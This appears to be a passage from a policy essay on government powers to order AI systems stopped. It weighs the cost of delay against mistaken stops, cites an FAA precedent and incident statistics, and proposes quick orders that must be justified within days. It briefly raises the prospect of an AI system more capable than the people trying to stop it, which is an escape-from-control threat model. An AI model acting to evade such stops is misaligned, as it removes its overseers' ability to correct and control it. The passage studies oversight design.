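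Every safeguard takes time, and some people think delay is the greater danger. *Governing AI R&D* points out that governments usually act after a disaster. For example, the United States created the FAA in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. Society could recover from that collision and make flying safer, but it might not get a second chance against an AI system more capable than the people trying to stop it.

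Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the AI incidents he studied. This cannot show that failures to stop are more common than mistaken stops, because those incidents would rarely include a needless stop that harmed only the developer and its customers.

The case for speed is strongest on the first day, when a stop causes little disruption and the harm might be permanent. By the second week, officials have had time to test their evidence and the developer has had time to answer it, so there is less reason to rush. A law can therefore let officials act within minutes but require them to persuade someone else within days that the order is justified.
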